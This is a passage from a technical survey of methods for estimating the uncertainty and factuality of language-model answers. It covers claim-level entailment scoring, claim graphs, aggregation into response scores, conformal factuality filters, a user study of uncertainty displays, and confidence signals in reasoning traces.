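where $H(a)$ is an entropy computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a claim about a birthplace, most of those tokens state the place, so little boilerplate remains to dilute the signal.

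This helped modestly. On biographies, the score averaged 0.72 AUROC over five open models, compared with 0.65 for CCP and 0.64 for the highest token entropy in the original claim. On LongFact, which covers a wider range of topics, the figures were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.54. Each dataset contributed only 50 topics.

The entropy score can also miss false claims because it doesn't measure whether the model's sampled answers match the claim. Suppose a generated text falsely states that Isabel Allende was born in Santiago. When asked separately where she was born, the model might output "Lima" every time. The entropy would then be low, and the false claim would be scored as likely to be true.

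For the study's main score, the model estimates how far the short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The score uses this estimate to adjust a measure of how many other sampled responses support the claim. Contradictions also lower confidence in later claims, with less effect on claims further away. The combined score averaged 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on LongFact over six models, compared with 0.83 and 0.72 for support from other samples alone. Most of the gain came from checking for contradictions. Lowering confidence in later claims added only 0.007 on biographies in a comparison on four models.

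As printed, the formula multiplies support by contradiction, so a claim with no support would get an uncertainty of zero. The implementation presumably reverses one of the terms.

### Agreement with other samples

The strongest part of that score was the simplest: generate more answers to the original prompt and check how many support the claim. Bouchard and colleagues call this claim-response scoring. For a claim $s$ and $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the confidence is

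$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j, s),$$

where $\eta$ measures how well an answer supports the claim. A language-inference model supplies the probability that the answer implies the claim, $p_e$, and the probability that it contradicts the claim, $p_c$. What remains is the probability that it does neither.

$\eta$ determines how to treat an answer that doesn't mention the claim. The table uses invented probabilities for the claim that Allende was born in Lima.

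| Sampled answer | $p_e$ | $p_c$ | Entailment, $p_e$ | Non-contradiction, $1-p_c$ | Contrasted, $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives Lima | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| gives Santiago | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| doesn't mention a birthplace | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The earlier method LUQ uses the contrasted version on whole sentences, and its variant LUQ-atomic uses it on claims. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims best for all five models on both datasets. Counting a claim's absence from an answer as evidence against it therefore seems to help, probably because a model includes facts it has learned well in most of its answers. But a true, minor detail can score low just because few answers include it.

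A long answer can be difficult for a language-inference model to compare with one sentence. **Matched-sentence scoring** splits the sampled answers into sentences too, takes the score of the best match from each answer, and averages those scores. It works poorly with non-contradiction (AUROC 0.48 to 0.60) because a sentence on an unrelated point doesn't contradict the original, so almost every sampled answer contains an apparent match.

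In **claim question answering**, an LLM turns the claim into a question, the original model answers it several times, and the score measures how well the answers agree. The score doesn't compare the answers with the claim itself, so a false claim can score well if the model consistently answers the question correctly.

**Claim graphs.** These methods collect the distinct claims from all the sampled answers and draw a line between a claim and every answer that supports it. Counting a claim's lines gives the same information as claim-response scoring. Other measures also use the rest of the graph. Closeness, for example, is

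$$\text{closeness}(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s,v)},$$

where $n$ is the number of distinct claims and $d(s,v)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim $s$ to another claim or answer $v$. The table shows an invented graph with three answers and four claims.

| Claim | Answers that support it | Share of answers | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
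| Q | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| R | 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| S | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Q and S each appear in one answer, but S scores higher because its answer also contains R, which answer 3 supports. A rare claim thus gets a higher closeness score if the rest of its answer agrees with the other answers.

### How the scorers compare

Bouchard and colleagues tested these families on Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples per prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded every claim and sentence against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each family for each model.

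| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim question answering | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence-response | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Matched sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentence question answering | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

The best claim scorer for each model and dataset reached between 0.67 and 0.80, while no sentence scorer exceeded 0.716. Graph scorers never beat claim-response scoring by more than 0.01, and that lead may be inflated because the researchers tried five graph measures and picked the best on the test data. Claim-response scoring needed no such choice because plain entailment always scored highest.

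Claim question answering was the weakest family of claim-scoring methods by a wide margin. It usually did worse than asking the model to rate each claim on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

A score that ranks claims well still needs a threshold before it can be used to flag any of them. Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds for claim scorers transfer well between the two datasets, with losses of at most 0.028 in F1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a threshold that flags almost nothing will transfer easily, and its F1 will be high if most claims are correct. For Llama's science and geography claims, 73% of which were correct, accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, and thresholds tuned on the same data gave about 0.84.

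### Why very small claims make bad questions

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to show why question answering gives poor results. The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan has also worked as a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model can give a different correct answer each time, and the method counts that disagreement as uncertainty. Asking who worked as an actor is worse, since thousands of people have. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the question already contains the claim.

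The earlier question about desert animals caused the same problem. Splitting an answer into very small claims makes the problem more common, because each claim may give only one item from a list. The full sentence about Ryan allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which the whole list answers.

The results partly support this explanation. Question answering worked better on sentences than on claims for all five models on biographies, but for only two of them on science and geography. The sentence version used two questions per sentence and the claim version used one per claim, so the extra question may have helped. An earlier form of semantic entropy for long answers, which uses questions about larger units containing several facts, had done better than claim question answering did here. Each of these comparisons changes something besides the size of the unit.

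### What each method costs

These methods need many extra generations because they rely on sampling. For an answer with 25 claims and ten extra samples, claim-response scoring needs 11 further generations, ten for the samples and one to extract the claims. A graph needs about 31 because the samples also have to be split into claims and merged. Question answering with one question and six answers per claim needs 176, though most are short. Claim-response scoring is also the easiest to run with fewer generations, since going beyond five samples usually added less than 0.01 AUROC.

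Factuality probes, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, need no extra samples. A probe predicts from the model's hidden states whether a claim is true, so one pass through the text is enough. Applying the probe takes very little computation. Each avoided sample would have been another full answer, so the method saves more computation with larger models and longer answers. Extracting the claims still requires one generation.

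A probe needs access to hidden states and labelled claims to train on, whereas claim-response scoring works with any commercial model. Results from the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues suggest that a single pass can be competitive in accuracy, at least on text similar to the training data.

### Are claims really easier to score than sentences?

Bouchard and colleagues conclude that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences. In their results, the best claim scorer had a higher AUROC than the best sentence scorer for every model on both datasets, but the claim and sentence AUROCs come from different tests.

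A sentence is wrong if any part of it is wrong, so only 35% to 58% of the sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims, depending on the model and dataset. AUROC depends on what the wrong items look like, not directly on these shares. A wrong sentence may contain four true statements and one false one, whereas a wrong claim contains little except the error.

The labels for claims and sentences also differ. The researchers removed subjective claims, such as that someone was an important artist, because nobody can verify them, but kept every sentence, including those with subjective remarks that the grader could mark as unsupported. A second grader also agreed with the first less often on sentences (82% to 85%) than on claims (89% to 92%), and noisier labels tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5.

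An idealised example shows how much of such a gap could come from the test and how much from the method. Suppose every sentence has five claims, and a wrong sentence has one false claim. Ten answers are sampled. Each true claim appears in a sampled answer with probability 0.8 and each false one with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

| What the method scores | What the labels describe | AUROC |
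|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim | claims | 0.99 |
| Lowest support among a sentence's claims | sentences | 0.97 |
| Support for the whole sentence at once | sentences | 0.86 |

Changing only the labels lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.97, because any of the five true claims in a correct sentence may get little support by chance. Scoring the sentence as a whole lowers the AUROC much further, because a sampled answer that leaves out a true detail then counts against the sentence as much as one that disagrees with a false detail. A sampled answer supports the whole sentence only if it includes all five claims, which happens 33% of the time for a correct sentence and 12% for a wrong one.

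Splitting sentences into claims helps in this example, but comparing 0.99 with 0.86 overstates how much. Real claims aren't independent, so the proportions could be quite different. In Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, sentences had about five claims each, and 72% of claims were correct. If errors fell at random, only about 20% of sentences would be fully correct, but the grader accepted 46%. Errors evidently cluster in certain sentences, and a sentence with several false claims should be easier to detect than one with a single error.

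A fair comparison would use the same labels for both methods. The researchers could have pooled the claim scores within each sentence and tested them on the sentence labels, or given every claim its sentence's score and tested that on the claim labels. Without such a test, the published gap doesn't show how much accuracy claim extraction adds. Scoring claims has a clearer practical benefit, since the user has only one statement to check when a claim is flagged, instead of about five when a sentence is flagged.

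## Combining claim scores into one score for the response

Readers can use claim scores to decide which statements to check, but some decisions concern the whole answer. For example, a company may want to withhold a chatbot's reply, or send it to a human expert, if the reply is too uncertain. This requires a single score for each reply, and the right way to compute it depends on what the score should measure.

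### Mean, minimum and product

Suppose an answer has $n$ claims, and $c_i$ is the estimated probability that claim $i$ is correct. The usual rules are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i c_i, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

The mean of the claim scores estimates the share of claims that are correct. The product estimates the chance that all of them are correct, if errors are independent. The minimum is the confidence of the least certain claim, which is the one to check first.

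The table compares two invented responses. A has nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.30, and B has ten claims at 0.85.

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.885 | 0.850 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Geometric mean | 0.847 | 0.850 |

A scores higher on the mean, with 1.15 expected false claims against 1.5 in B. B scores much higher on the minimum. The products are almost equal and both low, so someone who needs a text without any errors shouldn't rely on either response. But A is much easier to repair. Checking the claim at 0.30, and correcting it if necessary, raises the chance that the whole text is right to 0.63, while checking one claim in B raises it only to 0.23.

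The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ claim scores, the same length correction as for token probabilities. This correction is inappropriate for estimating whether every claim is true, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

### When errors come together

Averaging the claim probabilities doesn't require independent errors, because the expected number of correct claims is always the sum of their probabilities. Multiplying them to get the probability that every claim is correct does assume independence, and the result can be far off when errors are related.

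Suppose response B is a biography, and the only risk is that the model has confused two people with the same name, which would make all ten claims wrong. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.85, but multiplying the ten confidences still gives 0.197. In a milder case, the model confuses the two people 10% of the time, and otherwise gets each claim right independently with probability 0.944. Each claim still has a confidence of 0.85, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.51.

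An answer can be fully correct only if its lowest-scoring claim is correct, so the minimum score is an upper limit on the chance that the whole answer is correct. That limit is 0.30 for A and 0.85 for B. Their products are nearly equal, but multiplying the scores assumes that errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together, which is plausible in generated text because an early error can lead to later ones, B could be much more likely than A to be fully correct.

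The product becomes exact if each probability takes the earlier claims into account. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, score each claim on the assumption that all the claims before it are correct:

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{claim } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{claims } 1,\dots,i-1 \text{ correct}).$$

In the milder case of confusion, the first claim has a probability of 0.85 of being correct. If it is correct, the model is describing the right person, so each later claim has a probability of 0.944. Multiplying 0.85 by nine factors of 0.944 gives 0.51, the probability that all ten claims are correct. In practice, the scores come from a language model that rates each claim between 0 and 1, and these ratings are seldom accurate probabilities.

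Inaccurate claim scores distort the product much more than the mean. If ten independent claims each have a 0.90 chance of being correct but a method scores each at 0.80, the mean is off by 0.10, while the product is 0.11 instead of 0.35. An error of this size is realistic, since the calibration error of claim-response entailment was between 0.10 and 0.17 in the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues.

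### Which rule follows factuality best

Bouchard and colleagues combined their claim scores into a response score and measured its correlation with the share of the response's claims that were correct. The simple average did best overall, though the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

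This comparison favours the mean because the target is also an average over claims. A response with one serious error among 25 claims has a grade of 0.96, so a rule that marks it as doubtful correlates less well with the grades. The result shows that the mean is the best of these rules for estimating the share of correct claims, but not which rule best detects responses that contain an error. The researchers suggest the minimum for high-risk uses where any unsupported claim matters.

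The minimum may also work poorly on long answers. If an answer makes 20 to 30 claims, at least one true but minor detail will probably be missing from most of the sampled answers, so nearly every response would get a low minimum. Biographies with and without false claims would then get similar scores.

The table gives correlations for the average of three claim scores and for BERTScore, which compares the wording of whole sampled answers. Each cell gives the value for biographies, then for science and geography.

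| Score | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response, entailment | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.70 / 0.09 |
| Claim-response, non-contradiction | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| Claim question answering, non-contradiction | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.36 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
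| BERTScore | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.04 | 0.58 / −0.22 |

The best scorer for individual claims isn't always the best one to average. On science and geography, entailment ranked claims far better than question answering did, but its average followed the factuality of responses less closely for all five models. This is probably because the prompts asked for some facts about a topic, so the model could choose different facts each time. Average entailment, unlike non-contradiction, then partly measures how much the chosen facts vary.

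The length-normalised sequence probability described earlier is a baseline that takes less compute because it uses neither claims nor samples. On biographies, its correlation with factuality was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models. Both Gemini models reason before they answer by default, and their correlations may be low because this reasoning settles much of the wording, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

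For the two GPT models, BERTScore came within 0.01 of average entailment on biographies. Splitting those answers into claims therefore barely improved the response score, although it still showed which claims were uncertain. On science and geography, BERTScore was close to useless.

### Removing weak claims

A system can delete the doubtful claims and have a language model rebuild the answer from the rest, instead of only reporting a low score. Bouchard and colleagues tested this method, which they call uncertainty-aware decoding, at nine thresholds. For Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90.

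Of 100 claims, 72 are correct and 28 are false. The filter keeps 50 of them, about 45 correct and 5 false. It removes about 23 false claims and 27 correct ones, so more than half of the claims it removes are correct.

The rebuilt answer may also mislead readers because it shows no sign of the model's uncertainty. Bouchard and colleagues warn that people may trust the remaining errors more as a result, so their software returns the original answer and every claim's score along with the filtered version. Emmenegger and colleagues add that a model asked to turn the surviving claims into fluent text can introduce new false claims.

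### Setting the threshold for a stated error rate

A median threshold removes half of the claims whether or not they need removing. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead choose the threshold so that a stated share of filtered answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claim. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any score into a guarantee with the help of labelled examples:

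1. Collect $n$ answers, split them into claims, score the claims and have people label each one true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only claims above it leaves nothing false.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.
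4. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this value.

Suppose nine labelled answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70. A new answer's safe threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places among these nine. It is no higher than 0.70 in eight of those places, so the filtered answer is fully correct at least 80% of the time.

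At a threshold of 0.70, response A loses its weak claim and B keeps all its claims. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold rises to 0.90, and B loses every claim. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The method needs this convention because without it there might be no threshold strict enough.

The claims don't have to be independent, and the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Poor scores only mean that the filter deletes more true claims. The guarantee does need other conditions:

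- **Exchangeability.** The labelled answers and the new one must come from the same source, so that their order carries no information. A change in topic, users or model can break this condition.
- **Faithful merging.** The step that rebuilds the text must neither add claims nor drop any.
- **Sound labels.** "Correct" means whatever the annotators accepted. Mohri and Hashimoto also counted subjective claims as correct.

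The guarantee is also an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it can hold overall while results on one subject are much worse. Across random splits of Mohri and Hashimoto's data, which had only 50 prompts per task, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09.

In tests of the method on GPT-4, each claim's score was how often it appeared in five further samples. Before filtering, only 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims.

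Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a looser guarantee that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is correct, such as 70% for biographies. This is closer to what the mean of the claim scores estimates, the fraction of claims that are correct, than to what the product estimates, the probability that all of them are. The looser guarantee let the filter keep more claims, but they describe the gain as small.

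### Keeping more of the answer

The threshold in this method depends only on the highest-scoring false claim in each labelled answer, so one badly scored claim can make the filter stricter for every answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cutoff on individual claim scores with a cutoff on the product of claim scores. The filter sorts the claims from most to least confident, multiplies their scores one by one, and stops before the product falls below a threshold, apart from a random choice at the boundary.

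With a threshold of 0.60, the method keeps response A's nine strong claims, whose scores multiply to 0.63. It keeps only three of response B's claims, because a fourth would lower the product to 0.52. A cutoff of 0.70 on single claims would have kept all ten of B's claims, although ten claims at 0.85 are unlikely to all be true if their errors are independent. The method's guarantee doesn't depend on independence, because the threshold again comes from labelled answers. Noh and colleagues assume independence only to calculate how many claims an ideal filter could keep.

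The table gives the share of claims kept. The middle column shows results for a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that adapts the cutoff to each answer.

| Answers and target | One cutoff | Adapted cutoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |

The product is only part of the explanation, because this method also combined scores from three language models and set separate thresholds for different groups of answers. The 2% kept with a single cutoff on biographies is also far below the half that Mohri and Hashimoto kept at the same target. The texts and scores differed, but the contrast shows that a guarantee is little help in predicting how much of an answer will be kept.

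A single cutoff can meet its target on average but miss it for some groups, and setting a threshold for each group can correct this. With a single cutoff and a target of 80%, 84% of the medical answers with a low risk of false claims were fully correct after filtering, but only 73% of those with a high risk were. Group thresholds brought these to 79% and 80%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) similarly lets the threshold depend on features of the input and reports better reliability within subgroups.

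None of this helps if new questions differ from the labelled ones in ways that the groups don't capture. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones, the share of fully correct answers fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Giving more weight to labelled answers that resembled the test questions raised the share to between 75% and 84%.

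*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the single cutoff on models that had reference documents. When the cutoff was set using GPT-4's claims but applied to Qwen3-4B's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed it below the target. Adding enough such claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

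A filter can only delete claims, which is a particular problem when claims depend on each other. If it removes a wrong step from a maths solution, the steps that used it no longer make sense, and the correct step is still missing. Emmenegger and colleagues instead apply the threshold to complete answers. Their method samples answers from the model, accepts those whose product of conditional scores is high enough, and can abstain. On biographies and maths problems, it met the same error targets as filtering and produced more useful answers.

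### How people respond to the scores

A well-chosen score helps only if people use it sensibly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people in the United States answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Everyone saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong, and could follow the links in them or search the web before choosing yes or no.

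Each group of 48 saw a different display. One showed no uncertainty, and another showed a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third showed a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last showed the text with doubtful words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
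| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Claim and arguments | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answers were right or wrong. The shading had no significant effect on how much they checked. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so a mostly unshaded text looks reassuring. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

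The diagram is the closest of these displays to claim scores, and it reduced checking. People clicked 0.32 links and made 0.25 web searches per question with the diagram, compared with 0.56 and 0.34 with no display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. They still searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong. The single score for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it didn't significantly change agreement or the overall amount of checking.

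No display significantly changed the number of correct answers. The questions may have been too hard for laypeople to answer even with a web search, and the scores were often overconfident. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model wrote the other scores itself, and a bar, a diagram and shaded text may affect readers differently even when they show the same information.

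## Reading uncertainty in the reasoning or in the final answer

Scoring every claim in a biography makes sense because all of them should be true. A reasoning model, however, first writes a trace that may run to thousands of tokens and include ideas it later rejects, and then gives a short final answer. The user mostly wants to know whether that answer is right, but the evidence for judging it may be anywhere in the trace.

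Hesitation in a trace is hard to interpret. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows several solutions to a problem that asks for $a+b+c$ when $(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})^3$ is written as $a\sqrt{2}+b\sqrt{3}+c\sqrt{6}$. In one, Qwen3-4B correctly expanded the cube to $11\sqrt{2}+9\sqrt{3}$, but then wrote that a $\sqrt{6}$ term was missing, added $3\sqrt{6}$ and answered 23 instead of 20. A fine-tuned version of the model expressed the same doubt, rechecked the expansion and correctly concluded that $c$ is 0. A detector that only counts expressions of doubt would treat the two solutions alike.

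### Important words instead of the final answer

Scoring only the final answer applies the idea of exact answer tokens to reasoning models, but the trace often already contains the answer. If the last step ends with "so 12 apples are left", the model will almost certainly write 12 as its answer, whether or not 12 is right. "Haven" was similarly predictable after "New".

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, look for the doubt in the earlier steps. The model solves the problem in numbered steps, extracts keywords from each step, and rates how much each keyword matters to the final answer, from 1 to 10. If keyword $j$ has probability $p_j$ and importance $t_j$, the confidence is

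$$c = \frac{\sum_j t_j\,p_j}{\sum_j t_j}.$$

A keyword with several tokens first needs a probability of its own, such as the mean or minimum over its tokens.

Suppose a question asks which of two bands has more members. The trace gives one band four members (probability 0.90, importance 9) and the other five (0.40, importance 10). It also contains the keyword "band" (0.95, importance 2). The confidence is the average of these probabilities weighted by importance, which is 14/21, or 0.67. The name of the band in the final answer could still have a probability of 0.98, because it follows directly from the two numbers.

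The table compares the AUROC of the minimum token probability in the final answer with that of the keyword score, which uses the minimum within each keyword.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, answer → keywords | Llama 2 13B, answer → keywords |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine facts) | 0.57 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.68 |
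| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.59 |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| ASDiv (school maths) | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.61 |

The keyword score also beat the final-answer score with the mean probability and with TokenSAR, so it was ahead in all 30 comparisons, by 0.07 on average. The final-answer score was a weak baseline, never far above chance, and the keyword score was still below 0.70 in most of these results.

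This comparison shows that the steps contain information the answer's probabilities lack. It doesn't show that selecting keywords is necessary, because it doesn't include a score computed over all the tokens of the trace. Within the keyword method, the importance ratings helped.

Zhang and Zhang also gave the model parts of the trace when they asked it to judge its own answer. Keywords worked better for questions that combine facts, and whole steps worked better for maths, where a keyword is often a single digit that means little alone. The average gain was 0.044 AUROC, but that figure uses the better version for each type of task, so it is somewhat optimistic.

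### Windows and tails

A long trace dilutes local doubt even more than a long answer does. One remedy is to average over a short window of tokens and slide the window along the trace. With surprise $s_j$ at position $j$ and a window of $w$ tokens,

$$W_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} s_j, \qquad \text{trace score} = \max_i W_i.$$

The table applies this to two invented traces of 1,000 tokens each. Trace A leads to a wrong answer. Its tokens each have a probability of 0.95, except for 20 consecutive tokens near the middle, which each have a probability of 0.40. Trace B leads to a correct answer. Its tokens each have a probability of 0.93, except for one unusual word near the beginning, which has a probability of 0.05.

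| Rule | Trace A (wrong) | Trace B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprise of the whole trace | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Most surprising token | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| Highest 20-token window | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Highest 100-token window | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Last 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The collapse in trace A almost disappears in the global mean, which makes the correct trace look slightly more uncertain. Ranking the traces by their single most surprising token also gives the wrong order, because of one odd word. Averaging over a window gives the right order because it smooths out the odd word but not the longer collapse, though this advantage shrinks as the window grows beyond the length of the collapse. Reading only the tail fails here because the model's confidence had recovered by then.

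*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed such local scores for long traces. Its method, DeepConf, scores a trace by its least confident windows or by its tail, the last stretch of tokens. The main purpose is to choose among many traces for the same question by discarding the least confident ones and taking a vote among the rest. A score that improves voting doesn't necessarily detect errors better, because voting only compares traces for one question, while AUROC also compares traces for different questions.

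Liang and colleagues use much smaller windows, of six tokens, within each step. They define three step scores, which average the most uncertain windows, the first windows or the last windows. In their experiments, they average the most uncertain 3%. A step of 40 tokens has 35 windows, and 3% of 35 is about one, so the score for most short steps is that of the most uncertain window.

Their token score is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, and a higher (less negative) score means more uncertainty. For example, with three possible tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of −3.08, while three equal probabilities give −1.10.

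GUT combines the step scores with a graph of the reasoning. It samples ten traces, merges steps that a language-inference model judges to be equivalent, and connects the steps in the graph. Traces that branch more produce a more complex graph. The best version passes the step scores along the graph's connections to a final node, whose value is the uncertainty for the question.

On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, this version had a PRR of 0.82, against 0.61 for the best of 45 other methods. The AUROC results are less trustworthy, because for many of the other methods the two measures contradict each other. Mean token entropy, for example, had a PRR of 0.47, well above random, but an AUROC of 0.29, well below random. A reversed sign in one of the calculations could cause this. If the AUROCs are reversed, the best competitor's would be 0.75 instead of 0.65, and GUT's lead would fall from 0.21 to 0.12.

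In the ablations, merging equivalent steps mattered more than the step scores in GUT's best version. Much of GUT's performance therefore seems to come from agreement between traces rather than from where it reads the token probabilities, though the ablations don't compare the three window positions. Traces were limited to between 256 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the dataset, so the results are weak evidence about traces of many thousands of tokens.

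### Adding up uncertainty under small weight changes

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, read every token and add up the results. They ask how much the model's predictions depend on the exact values of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model writes its solution as usual. The researchers then add small random changes to some of the attention weights, in two different versions, and compute three quantities at each token:

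- total uncertainty, the entropy of the average of the two versions' distributions;
- aleatoric uncertainty, the average of the two versions' entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty, the first minus the second.

If one version gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each. The total uncertainty is 0.69, the aleatoric part 0.33 and the epistemic part 0.37. If both versions give each candidate 0.5, the total is again 0.69, but the epistemic part is zero. In principle, the epistemic part can therefore distinguish a model with unstable knowledge from one that has two equally good ways to continue.

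The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Qwen 2.5 7B. DeepScaleR is a collection of harder maths problems.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| DeepConf | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.65 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.74 |

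TokUR did much better than the other scores on the two harder sets, but DeepConf was slightly ahead on GSM8K. The DeepConf baseline combines the log-probabilities of the leading candidates at each token, and the study doesn't describe it as using the least confident window or the tail. The table therefore doesn't show whether a sum over the whole trace beats a local score.

The epistemic part, which the weight changes add, was usually no better than the aleatoric part. With small weight changes, the aleatoric part is probably close to ordinary entropy. The largest remaining difference from the mean-entropy baseline is that TokUR sums token scores instead of averaging them. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* found that longer maths solutions were wrong more often. A sum tends to grow with length, so length could explain a good part of TokUR's lead.

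A second experiment is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues divided TokUR's scores by length to choose among sampled solutions. They kept the best-scoring tenth of 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and took a majority vote among them. Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.9% accuracy with epistemic uncertainty and 59.4% with the average log-probability, a far smaller difference than in the table. But choosing among solutions to one problem is a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

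### Scoring steps during generation

Methods that need the final answer or several complete traces can't warn a user early. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from January 2026, pools the hidden states within each step and scores the step while the model is still writing. It also keeps a running score for the trace so far. The two scores can differ because a model may correct a wrong step later, or write a sound step that relies on an earlier mistake.

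Such a detector has to work without the final answer for most of the trace. Detectors that receive the complete output may rely on the answer even when their designers intend them to assess the reasoning.

### Replacing or removing the final answer

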